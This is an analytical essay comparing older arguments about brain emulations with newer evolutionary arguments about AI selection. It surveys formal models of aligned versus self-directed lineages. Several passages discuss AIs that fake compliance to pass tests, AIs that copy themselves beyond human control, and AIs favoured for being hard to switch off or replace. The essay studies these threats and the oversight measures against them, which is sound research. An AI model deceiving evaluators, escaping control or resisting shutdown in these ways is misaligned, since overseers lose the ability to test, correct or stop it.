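After ten cycles the number of harmful agents has fallen by almost 98%, so the inspectors would have good reason to be pleased. But nearly nine in ten of the remaining harmful agents are of the hidden kind, and their number is growing. The inspectors could still stop this growth by improving the tests until they catch more than one in eleven hidden agents per cycle, but they would have to know that there were still harmful agents to find.

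The example applies to breeders as well as ecosystems, provided the faulty agents have descendants. Retraining a model is different from killing bacteria because engineers can change every copy at once, except those outside their control.

Boudry agrees that feral AIs would be very hard to eliminate and thinks they will probably appear at some point. But he expects an arms race with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Well-behaved AIs would help hunt the feral ones. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. He makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, which he considers implausible.

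The comparison with parasites has a weakness that follows from Kulveit and colleagues' argument. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, which limits how much harm it can do and still spread. Feral AIs would need electricity and computers, and for now they would need people to maintain both. If machines took over that work, the limit would disappear. Boudry mentions that humans hunted several large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals were not very intelligent, whereas feral AIs would face competition from domesticated ones.

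Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves as evidence that a move to the ecosystem scenario is possible. They accept that this ability did not come from evolution. Since nobody knows how soon the danger might arrive, they appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protection against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, as when governments suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots that COVID itself caused more often. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

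### Turning the distinction into a test

Both sides therefore want humans to keep control of copying. The PNAS authors recommend central control that is "absolute and complete", according to one author's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. It is hard to see how that could apply to models whose weights are already public, and a regulator would also need to know which systems to worry about.

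Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter published in PNAS that July, propose an assessment based on five properties:

- whether a system can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether something makes those versions vary
- whether rewards, sales or survival select among them
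- whether the system can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account

They want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records showing where each prompt, memory and modified model came from. They also propose releasing an agent only if it cannot rent its own computers or deploy itself without supervision, and if its makers can revoke any variant. Besides asking the usual questions about a system's abilities, evaluators would ask whether it can become a lineage.

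A system can have inheritance, variation and selection and still be harmless. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market had all three, but its agents could only answer arithmetic questions. By contrast, an ordinary commercial agent may have a browser, a payment account and a memory that lasts for months, but leave no descendants when its owner cancels it.

Rana and Singh refer to thresholds but give no numbers for how much persistence or variation is too much. Their release conditions are mostly prohibitions, and the strictest concern who controls copying. These conditions are easier to check than an AI's motives. An inspector can find out whether an agent is able to rent a server without determining whether it is selfish, deceptive or imitating a person with those traits.

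## The premises compared: kept, altered, dropped and new

An emulation would easily meet all five of the criteria in Rana and Singh's proposal. The emulated lawyer in Hanson's example can start a copy of herself if somebody lends her the money for the hardware. Her copies keep what she has learned and learn different things afterwards, wages select among them, and they can sign contracts and spend money. An ordinary deployed model meets few of the criteria, because its owner decides how many instances run and most instances pass nothing on to later ones. Writers have still reached similar conclusions about emulations and deployed models, so it matters which premises the two arguments share.

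Hendrycks derived the newer argument from Lewontin's conditions, not directly from the older argument, and his reference list contains nothing by Hanson or Shulman. He cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for its example of a machine that maximises paperclips. In an appendix, he contrasts his "evolutionary" view with the view that faulty training will give a dangerous goal to a single AI in the top laboratory's server room. The two arguments probably share premises because both need them.

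| Premise | Emulation version | Deployed-model version | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying is cheap | Another trained worker costs only the hardware to run it | Another instance costs only computing power | Kept |
| Copies inherit traits | A copy has its original's memories, skills and values | Instances share weights, but successors and imitations only resemble the original | Kept, but looser |
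| Resources are scarce | Copies compete for hardware and pay for it out of wages | Products compete for customers, money and computing power | Kept |
| No authority sets the terms | Without a singleton, careful countries fall behind | Without coordination, careful firms and states fall behind | Kept |
| What people copy | A whole person | Weights, prompts, designs and training methods | Altered |
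| Which traits win | Productivity, ceaseless work, indifference to deletion, perhaps lost consciousness | Usefulness, flattery, deception, power-seeking, being hard to remove | Altered |
| How fast it goes | The economy doubles in months or weeks | Firms replace models every few months, perhaps much faster later | Altered |
| Who loses | Mainly the emulations, whose lives may lose their value | Mainly living people, who lose control | Altered |
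| Minds start with human values | Yes, those of the scanned person | No, motives come from training | Dropped |
| Wages fall to subsistence | Yes, to about the cost of hardware | Models earn no wages, though their prices can fall towards running costs | Dropped for AI systems |
| Copies must consent | Yes | Nobody asks them | Dropped |
| Firms and customers decide on copying | In part, as investors, lenders and software sellers | Yes | Older than it looks |
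| The systems are opaque | Nobody understands the brain's design, but inspectors can check loyalties | Nobody can reliably read a model's motives | Partly new |
| Institutions stay humane only while they need people | Only hints | Yes | New as a full argument |

### Inheritance, competition and pace

An emulation economy would combine plenty of variation with exact copying. Language models usually have only one of the two. Instances of the same model are exact copies and hardly differ, while models from different companies differ a great deal but pass on only what engineers manage to reproduce in the next release. Prompts and fine-tuned versions of public models come closest to the emulation case, because people can copy them exactly and then change them a little.

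The premise that no authority controls all the competitors changed least. Shulman warned in 2010 that competition could force lineages to adopt software changes that made them more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values, because a lineage that held back could fall below subsistence. Hendrycks makes the same argument about companies, saying that competition erodes safety by pushing them to weaken their safeguards.

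The two arguments differ in pace partly because the fast phase begins at different points. Hanson's economy speeds up as soon as emulations are cheap, whereas Hendrycks starts with ordinary products and expects rapid change once AIs develop other AIs. Hendrycks then assumes even more speed than Hanson, supposing that an AI might think a million times faster than a person, which would give it eleven days of thought for each second of ours. In the Future Thinkers interview *Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that emulations would not want to run much more than a thousand times faster than people, because that would make it harder to deal with others in their city.

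Hendrycks's newer version of the argument depends less on fast economic growth than Bostrom's does. Bostrom's case against local remedies is weak if a careful country would take centuries to fall behind. In Hendrycks's example, a company stops checking its advertising AI after one good year, which could happen even in an economy growing at 2%.

### Wages and prices

In the older argument, the subsistence wage removed emulations whose work did not cover the cost of their hardware, and it determined how the others lived. Only the first effect carries over to language models. If Anna and Ben were language models that drafted 10 and 11 contracts a day on identical hardware, competition among sellers would still push the price towards 91 cents a contract. Anna's work would then not cover the cost of her hardware, and her owner would withdraw her from sale. But the lower price would not make either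 model's day harder, because neither has to pay rent.

When Future Thinkers asked Hanson why emulations would work for ordinary humans, he answered that most people and animals in history had lived at subsistence, working most of the time to get just enough to survive. Language models don't need a reason to work, because they answer questions when a company runs them.

A model that does a job for less than a person can live on threatens that person's livelihood just as an emulation would. The older literature paid little attention to people in that position. Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), complained that only about 2% of *The Age of Em* was about the lives of biological humans, although Hanson expected them to earn no wages.

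### Who decides on copying

Much of what the newer version says about commerce is already in the older texts. Shulman expected the market for emulations to resemble "a hybrid of modern software markets and Malthusian population growth", and he saw that the two conflict, because anyone who pays to improve an emulation has to earn the money back, which is impossible if copies multiply freely.

Suppose that ordinary emulations draft 10 contracts a day on hardware that costs $10 a day, so that contracts sell for $1. A developer spends $1 million on an emulation that drafts 12 a day on the same hardware. Each copy earns $12 a day, $2 of it profit. If copies multiply without limit, the price falls to about 83 cents and the profit disappears. If the developer runs only 10,000 copies, too few to affect the price, it recovers its $1 million in 50 days.

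The developer therefore wants fewer copies than the market could support. Shulman thought that patents and copyright could help, but that people would be far more tempted to pirate emulations than any existing program, because labour is a much larger part of business costs than software is. A superorganism could avoid relying on the law by limiting how often it copies itself. Companies that sell access to language models limit copying by keeping the weights on their own machines. In both cases, fitness depends on how much copying earns for whoever controls it, which already resembles a breeder scenario.

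Bostrom came even closer to the present market in 2004, when he named one of the suppliers to his outsourcing emulations "Arithmetic-Modules Inc." The emulations, like the customers of Hendrycks's advertising AI, delegate more because it gets them better results, and both lose abilities they stop using. Hendrycks mentions a 2021 survey in which two-thirds of respondents could not spell "separate", and links this to spellcheckers. Unlike a person who forgets how to spell, an emulation that outsources enough of itself may no longer have a mind.

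Hanson's lawyer can be copied only if she agrees, somebody finances the hardware, and an employer wants the work. Copying a deployed model still requires a financier and a customer, but the model, which does the work, has no part in the decision.

### Accepting deletion and resisting it

The two versions of the argument seem to contradict each other about self-preservation. Hanson and Shulman thought selection would favour emulations that accept deletion, while Hendrycks thinks it will favour AIs that are hard to switch off.

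Both predictions can be right, because they concern different things. A superorganism can lose a member without much harm, but losing the saved state from which it makes its members would be far more serious. Similarly, ending a conversation doesn't affect how many instances a company starts tomorrow, but withdrawing the product ends them all. Selection could therefore favour a product that customers find hard to cancel, even if each instance ends without resistance. The way instances behave when they end is thus weak evidence about whether a model would resist being replaced.

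The two versions also start from different motives. Emulations would inherit people's dread of death, which selection could then weaken. A language model is not a scan of a person's brain, so any such motive must come from its training or later use. Boudry and Friederich describe a possible source that requires no selection among AIs. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a capable AI may protect itself in order to finish its task. If he is right, signs of self-preservation in a deployed model would not show that market competition had produced it.

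### Whose loss counts

Bostrom feared a future without conscious minds, yet Hendrycks advises developers not to build AIs that are able to suffer or that deserve rights.

These positions are compatible as long as people are still around. Hendrycks wants machines without moral claims because he expects people to live alongside them and wants people to stay in control. But if his precautions failed and AIs displaced people anyway, building only unconscious machines would have produced the empty society that Bostrom described, so the advice is much safer for someone who expects people to keep control.

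The AIs' welfare remains part of the newer argument. Hendrycks argues that uncontrolled evolution would be bad for them too, because species in arms races waste resources on weapons and armour and often end up no better off. But he treats this as an additional reason to restrain evolution, whereas the emulations' own lives were Bostrom's central concern.

### Checking what a system wants

The emulation argument also involved opacity, since engineers would copy brains they did not understand. But writers on emulations expected to be able to check the results. Shulman proposed exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software, which together would give a clear picture of a copy's loyalties. Bostrom suggested in a footnote that an emulation could copy itself before a risky change and give the copy the power to reverse the change within a fixed period.

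Developers can use similar methods on language models. They can repeat a test thousands of times from the same starting point and use an older model to judge a newer one, but they lack Shulman's confidence in the result.

Hendrycks points out that societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm attributes this partly to predatory people restraining themselves when they are likely to be caught. Hendrycks concludes that an AI might do the same in tests. But his evidence comes from human beings, so it counts at least as strongly against Shulman's tests of emulations. Shulman could reply that observing the software directly would reveal disloyalty that doesn't show in behaviour, but people would need to know what a disloyal thought looks like in a brain they do not understand.

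The newer part of the premise is that opacity can increase. The design of an emulation's mind is as hard to understand as the human brain, and competition does not initially change that. In Hendrycks's history of AI, by contrast, competition kept making systems harder to understand.

### Institutions and the people they need

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. This argument has only scattered forerunners in the older literature. Bostrom worried that powerful agents might influence governments to pass laws that unfairly favoured those agents, but he did not explain why governments would give in, or what had stopped them from doing so before.

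One reason for the gap may be that an emulation economy would still depend on persons. Emulated soldiers, officials and taxpayers could refuse to cooperate, so a government would have to consider their wishes, though it would have less reason to listen to biological humans. Even so, the emulations would probably want secure property rights, and seizing humans' shares and houses would alarm emulations that owned property. Language models own nothing, so human savers could not count on them as allies, and the newer version therefore describes a more dangerous situation on this point.

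### Language models in Shulman's argument

We can test directly how much the arguments depend on the substrate by swapping the two kinds of system and going through each argument again.

Shulman's first step was to use a fresh copy of a rested worker for each short task, and language models work much like this by default. For longer jobs, Shulman wanted new "snapshots" of an emulation once it had learned what the job required. An operator of a language model can similarly save a briefing and start a hundred instances from it. An instance can end after its task without holding any theory of personal identity or being persuaded to accept its end.

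The step still holds, but it no longer gives one lineage an advantage over another. In Shulman's argument, superorganisms outcompete emulations that refuse deletion, whereas every AI company can end its model instances when their work is done. The nearest counterpart to his self-concerned emulation is a human worker, who gets tired and cannot send a fresh copy to each meeting. His productivity argument therefore becomes an argument about competition between models and people. It fits this case less well, because people spend their wages on food and housing and do not need the computers that the models run on.

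Shulman's premise about experimenting on copies applies to language models almost unchanged, except that the experiments no longer need willing subjects. Developers can discard a failed version without asking anyone's permission. Whether they owe that version any consideration depends on whether it can suffer, which Shulman's economic reasoning does not settle.

Shared loyalty carries over less easily to language models. Two instances of the same model may negotiate with each other, one for a buyer and the other for a seller. Both are disposed to help their own customer, so one bargains for a lower price and the other for a higher one. Members of a superorganism, by contrast, want the same outcome, such as a richer lineage. Identical instances would form a superorganism only if the model also had some goal that stayed the same whoever was using it. Identical weights make such a goal possible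 but do not guarantee it.

The treaties between states have a related problem, because a state that is unsure of its own model's goals would gain little security from sending that model to inspect a rival. Shulman's example of a nuclear war fails as long as people govern, because nobody could restore the dead citizens from a file.

In a January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to "intelligent software programs" in general and predicted that selection would favour superorganisms among them. But the evidence in his published paper is about people. Software not copied from a human would need another source of devotion to the group. Language model instances end whether or not they are willing, so the hard part is explaining why they would have a common cause.

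### Emulations in Hendrycks's argument

The reverse substitution replaces Hendrycks's advertising AI with copies of an experienced marketing manager. Her employer would probably still relax its checks and give her control of a budget after a good year, as companies already do with employees. But she has a reputation to protect and might report an employer that told her not to get caught. A dishonest company would therefore look for a manager who didn't mind that instruction, and it could then run as many copies of him as it liked. This step of the argument still holds, although the company now selects a person with weak scruples instead of writing weaker instructions.

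The argument from kinship leads to the opposite conclusion for emulations. In an appendix, Hendrycks treats selfishness and altruism as matters of shared information, so helping someone with similar information can count as selfish. A new emulation's information is extremely similar to that of the person it came from, and it remembers that person's friends and family. Hendrycks would therefore have to predict that early emulations favour at least some living people. This favouritism could fade as copies made further copies and lost touch with their originals' families.

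Reciprocity gives people less protection. For an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a person, an hour's meeting with us would take about six weeks of subjective time, which it could spend doing business with other emulations. Even emulations that were fond of biological humans might find them slow to work with and lose a lot of other business by dealing with them.

An emulation would also be much harder to remove. Hendrycks warns that some AIs may take on human traits that appeal to our compassion, and that governments might respond by granting them a right not to be "killed". An emulation would have those traits from the beginning. It could argue for that right in court, and its claim might well be just.

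This creates serious problems for his advice to withhold rights from AIs for the next several decades and to avoid building any that can suffer. Nobody could be confident that a faithful emulation of a person couldn't suffer, and withholding rights from emulations might mean allowing companies to own and delete persons.

Granting emulations full rights would not be simple either, because they could copy themselves. An emulation that made 1,000 copies before an election would gain 1,000 votes for its side. Hendrycks worries that rights would limit people's influence over which AIs spread. That worry is even more serious for emulations, but the policy he draws from it is much harder to defend in their case.

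His proposal for an artificial conscience, however, would be largely unnecessary at first, because an emulation of a decent person would already have a conscience. Competition might later weaken it, so Shulman's advice to choose the first emulations carefully would matter more than adding an artificial conscience.

In both directions, the economic steps of the argument survive better than the steps about motives. When systems are cheap to copy, competitors are under pressure to use them, and one firm or country that holds back does not stop the others. But the systems' motives, their concern for each other and people's obligations to them all depend on the substrate. Boudry and Friederich call natural selection "substrate-neutral", meaning that it begins wherever certain minimal conditions hold, but the traits it favours differ from one substrate to another.

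### What emulation-era writers made of other AI

In his 2016 criticism of Hanson, Caplan argued that emulations would differ only modestly from other AI in practice, because people would choose robot-like humans to emulate. He found it silly to discuss the emulations' love lives and religion. If he is right, it matters less that the newer version of the argument drops human values, because employers would have selected against many of those values before the first copy began work. The change from emulations to language models supports his view on productivity but not on rights, because an emulated person with no interest in love or religion would still be a person.

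In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes emulations as a form of artificial intelligence and a good guess for the source of the next great economic transition. He was still presenting the scenario in 2023, seven years after his book came out. Foresight Institute's *What if Cheap Emulations?* summarises a workshop talk in which he said the emulation era would start in the next century or so and the transition would take less than a decade.

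He thought this could happen without other AI failing. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that no single team was likely to invent human-level AI in one great leap, which would leave plenty of work for emulations whenever they arrived. He thought his scenario would remain "pretty relevant" even if emulations earned only 10% of world income soon after they appeared. On this view, emulations and language models could compete in the same economy, and each emulation's wage would depend partly on how cheaply a language model could do the same job.

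Others thought that language models had already taken the emulations' place. In *Welcome to the decade of Em*, a short forum post, Ozyrus (2023) argued that Hanson had expected brain scanning to produce emulations in about a hundred years and had not anticipated transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Ozyrus also pointed to AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model pursue a goal through a series of steps. The comparison works for copyable labour, but not for the parts of Hanson's book that depend on emulations having been people.

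Hanson compared emulations with language models on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He also likened human brains to legacy software and discussed a return to a Malthusian world after the present "dream time". The conversation also covered the moral weight of AIs and whether people would enslave them, questions that his emulations had raised more sharply.

Hanson's clearest statement about what carries over is in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he argued that people should not regard future human-level AIs as competing aliens, because they are our descendants. He called an instinct to fight them because they are strange an evolutionary mistake, since natural selection generally favours helping one's descendants, even very different ones. On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) quotes the passage and accuses Hanson of a basic confusion.

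Whether AIs count as our descendants depends on whether we measure descent by genes or by shared information. AIs carry none of our genes, and Hendrycks means genetic relatedness when he writes that we are far more closely related to cows than to AIs. But language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so if we measure by shared information, as Hendrycks's own appendix does, their relatedness to us is not obviously close to zero. Hanson can reasonably call language models descendants in this cultural sense, but he cannot then use what biological selection favours to show that we should help them.

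Bostrom had already objected to taking moral guidance from fitness. He wrote in 2004 that if a plague killed every mammal, the pathogen would have proved fitter, but that would not make the outcome good. Hanson's readers might still want to help AIs for other reasons, such as the AIs having worthwhile lives or carrying on projects that people care about. Those reasons would depend on what the AIs were like, which descent alone would not determine.

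Hanson and Hendrycks both expect AIs to change greatly once people stop controlling them, but they give opposite advice. Hanson wants us to free our artificial descendants to adapt and choose what they become, while Hendrycks wants to withhold rights from AIs for decades so that people can influence which ones spread. Hanson's advice brings back the AIs' own choice, which the newer argument had dropped. His emulations could refuse to make copies, and their consent was his main reason for thinking that the copies' lives would be worth living. Nobody asks a language model for consent before starting another instance, so anyone who extends his optimism to language models needs other evidence that their existence is good for them.

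## What mathematical models and simulations show

Hendrycks made his case mostly in words. In the April 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that a claim about the future of the world needed more than a verbal argument. He noted that economics and evolutionary biology have many formal models and asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built one.

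Cowen wanted any such model to reflect that, at least in the early days, people will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, as they already did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He also wanted it to include the principal-agent contracts that people can offer AIs, which tie rewards to results because an employer cannot watch all the work. Cowen thought AIs that were indifferent to risk might then work as well as people could want. AIs that disliked risk would shirk somewhat, and if they shirked altogether, people would stop investing in them.

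Contracts are better suited to emulations than to language models, because an emulated lawyer wants her wages, while payment doesn't motivate a deployed model unless training has given it a goal that the payment serves. Later modellers took up human choice, and by the end of 2026 several had published models in which people influence which AIs multiply.

### Helping people as insurance

The most detailed of these models is in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), by two financial economists at MIT. Each AI instance in the model chooses between two actions. An aligned instance spends part of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work, while a self-directed instance spends everything on multiplying. Instances that share a policy, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting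 three months to a year.

Serving people in general gives a lineage no advantage over its rivals. If aligned AIs make people richer, and richer people run more AIs of every kind, self-directed lineages gain just as much without putting any resources into serving people. Selection favours the service only if people give something back to the particular instances that provided it.

In the model, people do this mainly after failures. The instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so a single flaw, power failure or coordinated shutdown can stop all of them at once. People then restore some instances, and they prefer those that have served them. A lineage's long-run growth is

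I(f) = p log[f·a₁ + (1 − f)·b₁] + (1 − p) log[f·a₂ + (1 − f)·b₂],

where f is the share of its instances that take the aligned action and p is the probability of a shock in any one generation. An aligned instance leaves a₁ copies on average after a shock and a₂ in a normal period. A self-directed instance leaves b₁ and b₂. The formula uses logarithms because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one near-total loss can cancel many good periods. Over a long enough time, the lineage with the highest I outnumbers all the others.

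In an example with made-up numbers, each period is normal with probability 0.9 and a shock with probability 0.1. In a normal period, self-directed copies double and aligned copies increase by a factor of 1.5. In a shock, a lineage keeps 1% of its self-directed copies and 50% of its aligned ones. The expected log growth of a wholly self-directed lineage is therefore 0.9 × ln 2 + 0.1 × ln 0.01 = 0.163 per period.

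| Lineage | Normal period | Shock | Expected log growth | Growth over nine normal periods and one shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All self-directed | × 2 | × 0.01 | 0.163 | × 5 |
| All aligned | × 1.5 | × 0.5 | 0.296 | × 19 |
| 38% aligned | × 1.81 | × 0.20 | 0.371 | × 41 |

The self-directed lineage has the highest average, at 1.8 copies per instance per period, compared with 1.4 for the aligned lineage. But each shock undoes between six and seven doublings of its growth. The mixed lineage grows slightly more slowly in normal periods but keeps enough aligned copies to recover quickly after a shock. This result doesn't require any of the AIs to foresee the shock or care about people.

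This is an exception to Hendrycks's claim that selection tends to produce selfish AI, though most of the favoured lineage is still self-directed. Brennan, Lo and Zhao apply the same framework to rules of conduct in a companion paper, *Alignment by Socialization* (2026). In their model, a lineage whose copies all pursue their assigned task dies out the first time the environment rewards good conduct instead.

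### Two thresholds

When people restore AIs but give them no other reward, the aligned share that selection favours is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1),

with anything below zero counting as zero and anything above one as one. The cost of the aligned action, c, is the fraction of an instance's resources that it uses up. Targeting accuracy, s, is the probability that people restore an aligned instance, and they restore a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. Human restoration adds h_H copies for each instance that receives it, and the lineage adds h_A for every instance without human help.

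The three terms are the value of the insurance, the loss from people helping self-directed instances by mistake, and the loss from the lineage's ability to recover by itself. In the example, c = 0.25, s = 0.98, h_H = 0.51 and h_A = 0, so the favoured share is 0.40 − 0.02 − 0 = 0.38.

Less accurate targeting reduces this share. In the example, it reaches zero when accuracy falls to about 76%. At that accuracy, which is still much better than chance, people would help aligned AIs more often than the others, but not often enough to offset the disadvantage of providing the service.

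The other threshold concerns independence. The favoured aligned share falls to zero once a lineage can restore about 21% of its own copies. Aligned copies would then survive a shock at a rate of 71%, compared with 22% for self-directed ones, but shocks are too rare for this difference to make up for what aligned copies lose in normal periods. If self-directed copies can restore themselves to 50%, the share is zero even when aligned copies have the same ability and also receive human help. Lo and Zhao show that beyond a certain level of independence, even perfect targeting cannot make selection favour any alignment.

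These results assume that instances of one lineage choose their actions independently. If they all do the same thing in each generation, the lineage cannot hedge by mixing actions, and selection favours either complete alignment or none. In the example, complete alignment wins, at 0.296 to 0.163, but this would reverse if a lineage could restore just 3% of its copies. Deployed instances share their weights and often their instructions, so they may well act alike, and the outcome would then be more fragile than it appears from the 21% figure.

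Selection can also push lineages towards independence. Suppose a lineage can spend resources either on serving people or on its own backup systems. In the example, each unit spent on service yields roughly two units of extra survival in a shock (0.49 / 0.25). Once a unit spent on backups yields more than that, selection switches entirely from service to backups. The switch is abrupt, so years of reliable service would give little warning of it.

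Population growth can have the same effect without any technical progress. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's share of that help shrinks as the AI population grows. In the example, a lineage that can restore just 1% of its copies can grow without people, and selection stops favouring alignment once the population is about twenty times larger. This applies to repairs that use up labour or hardware, but not to a software patch, which can fix every copy at once.

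### Careful people and free riders

Finding out which AIs deserve restoring takes effort. Lo and Zhao divide people into those who choose carefully and those who restore AIs at random. If everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, careful people make an extra effort but gain no more than the others, and selection among people eliminates the careful ones. Bostrom had made a similar point in 2004 about paying for conscious beings to survive.

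Careful people can persist if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if there are enough of them. In the example, if careful people are 98% accurate and everyone else picks at random, at least 55% of people must be careful for average accuracy to exceed 76%. Below 76%, selection favours no alignment, so careful people have no benefit to keep and their share of the population continues to fall.

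This part of the model poorly describes how societies pay for inspection, because it treats carefulness as a heritable trait that spreads over human generations, whereas a government can tax everyone and hire inspectors within a year. For deployed language models, the more pressing problem is that the restorer is usually the company that owns the model. A company may perfectly identify which models make money and still restore some that harm the public, so accuracy as the owner measures it can be high while s is low.

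### When some alignment is too little

Selection may favour some alignment and still leave people worse off. In Lo and Zhao's model, aligned activity speeds up human population growth, self-directed activity slows it, and both effects become stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If that influence has no upper limit, people need an aligned share of at least

harm / (benefit + harm),

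where both quantities are per unit of AI activity. If the two are equal, the required share is 50%. The 38% in the example would then fall short. Such an AI population would keep serving people with more than a third of its instances while the human population shrank towards zero.

That outcome also requires an AI population that can grow without human help and faster than the human population. If AIs cannot restore themselves, and a shrinking human population can restore fewer and fewer of them, they cannot drive human numbers to zero. Each shock then cuts AI numbers more deeply, and the AIs do less harm. The human population might still decline severely first.

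Between these cases, the outcome can depend on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with AIs that could partly restore themselves and human restoration that grew with the human population. In 52% of them, the aligned share passed the required level within ten human generations, after which the human population kept growing. One successful run had five shocks in the first generation, while one that ended in human decline had only one. Frequent failures held the AI population back long enough for people to become more useful to it.

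The direction of these results is more informative than the population figures. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI reduces human growth, without deriving this from wages, land use or anything else. Their model therefore shows what would follow from such harm but gives no reason to expect it.

### Selection by penalties and tests

People can also control AI more directly, by refusing to run an AI that misbehaves. Lo and Zhao add a penalty under which an AI leaves fewer copies if testers judge it self-directed. They compare four types of AI: one that ignores the penalty, one that complies, one that spends resources to look compliant, and one that spends resources to copy itself where people have no control.

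In their example, complying reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking compliance by 15%, and escaping by 20%, and testers misjudge one AI in ten. Compliant AIs grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, AIs that ignore the rules grow faster. Above it, fakers do, because harsh penalties also fall on the compliant AIs that testers misjudge, while fakers always pass. At a penalty of 90%, compliant AIs grow at 82% of the unrestricted rate and fakers at 85%. If testers erred only 1% of the time, compliant AIs would grow fastest under any penalty above about 10%, so reducing mistakes can help more than raising penalties.

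Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, used simulated models to study imperfect tests in more detail. Each model is a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, which represents its effect on the world, and an alignment signal, which represents how good it looks on a test. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. Models with better test scores leave more copies. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

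The correlation between signal and true value had the largest effect on the share of deceptive beliefs in the final population, which averaged 34.7% with no correlation and fell to zero with perfect correlation. Stronger selection made populations settle faster but barely changed the final deceptive share, which was between 19.0% and 21.4% at every strength. Giving more weight to a test therefore did little to make up for what the test failed to measure.

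In a later version, beliefs came from three groups, which Eicher labelled benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the starting beliefs, the final deceptive share was 31.8%. The two figures measure different things, so they do not show that the deceptive share tripled. The final figure counts any belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including some from the neutral group.

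The result is clearer with mutation, where Eicher let copies swap some of their beliefs for new ones, roughly as fine-tuning changes a model. Under strong selection, average test scores rose from 0.70 to 0.96. But with mutation, the average true value fell slightly when Eicher made selection stronger, from −0.058 to −0.083. A company that looked only at its test results would have seen a large improvement and missed this decline.

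Eicher also tried several remedies. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs, when done alone, lowered true value by 0.060. Improving the evaluators reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Combining both with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.122, with no significant change in test scores. The combined result is encouraging, but the simulation assumes that evaluators improve over time. Eicher also did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

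### AIs that design their successors

Mutation in these simulations is random, whereas an AI that helps design its successor changes it deliberately. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, therefore replaces random mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people give it. Harris treats the process as one-way because a redesigned AI may have little in common with its parent.

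Fitness does not necessarily rise when programs design their successors. If every program in a line designs a slightly worse successor, fitness can fall to zero, and people cannot prevent this by giving more resources to better programs if no better ones exist. Long-run success depends on how well a program's whole line of descendants does, so a less fit program that designs good successors can beat a fitter one that designs bad ones.

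Harris proves that fitness approaches its highest reachable level if that level is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy that only ever reproduces itself. He calls the second condition η-locking. Locked copies preserve what the lineage has already achieved when later designs fail. Companies can similarly keep old weights on file, though weights that nobody runs have no share of the population.

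Harris then supposes that evaluators' decisions depend on both capability and deception:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception.

If a program can earn up to 10 units of computing power through real ability and up to 3 by fooling evaluators, it can earn at most 13 in total. A population that approaches 13 must approach the maximum for both ability and deception. No program has to give up ability to become more deceptive, because Harris assumes that the two evolve independently.

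The proof depends on deception giving programs an advantage. If evaluators usually discover it and cut the program's resources, as Boudry argues companies do, honesty may be the most successful strategy. Harris's result applies to deception that evaluators miss. He suggests basing reproduction on objective, automated measures so that programs gain nothing by fooling a human judge, though they might still exploit flaws in the measures. Such measures are easier to find for mathematics than for business advice.

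Disaster is also possible when average fitness is high. If one bad program can cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter much that nearly all the others are excellent. Harris shows that the expected benefit to people can then fall without limit, even as fitness approaches its maximum.

Directed change may also be faster than ordinary selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), another companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, compares three kinds of population: those that rely on selection alone, those that pass on what they learn, and those that generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. When learning works well enough, populations that test their own variants adapt fastest and those that rely on selection alone adapt slowest. Speed is therefore no reason to think that deliberate design makes evolutionary arguments irrelevant, although design does change which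 traits appear in the first place.

In Harris's and Eicher's models, people or their tests control which AIs multiply, so both describe breeder scenarios. Both models support Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome depends on what the breeders respond to. They also show that controlling which AIs are copied is not enough to produce obedient AI if breeders respond to appearances.

### Which results carry over to emulations

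Long-run growth matters for both emulations and language models. Hanson had already argued that selection among emulations favours the highest long-term return, which is close to what Lo and Zhao's formula measures. Copies of one emulation might also fail together, because they share the original's weaknesses and perhaps the same hardware.

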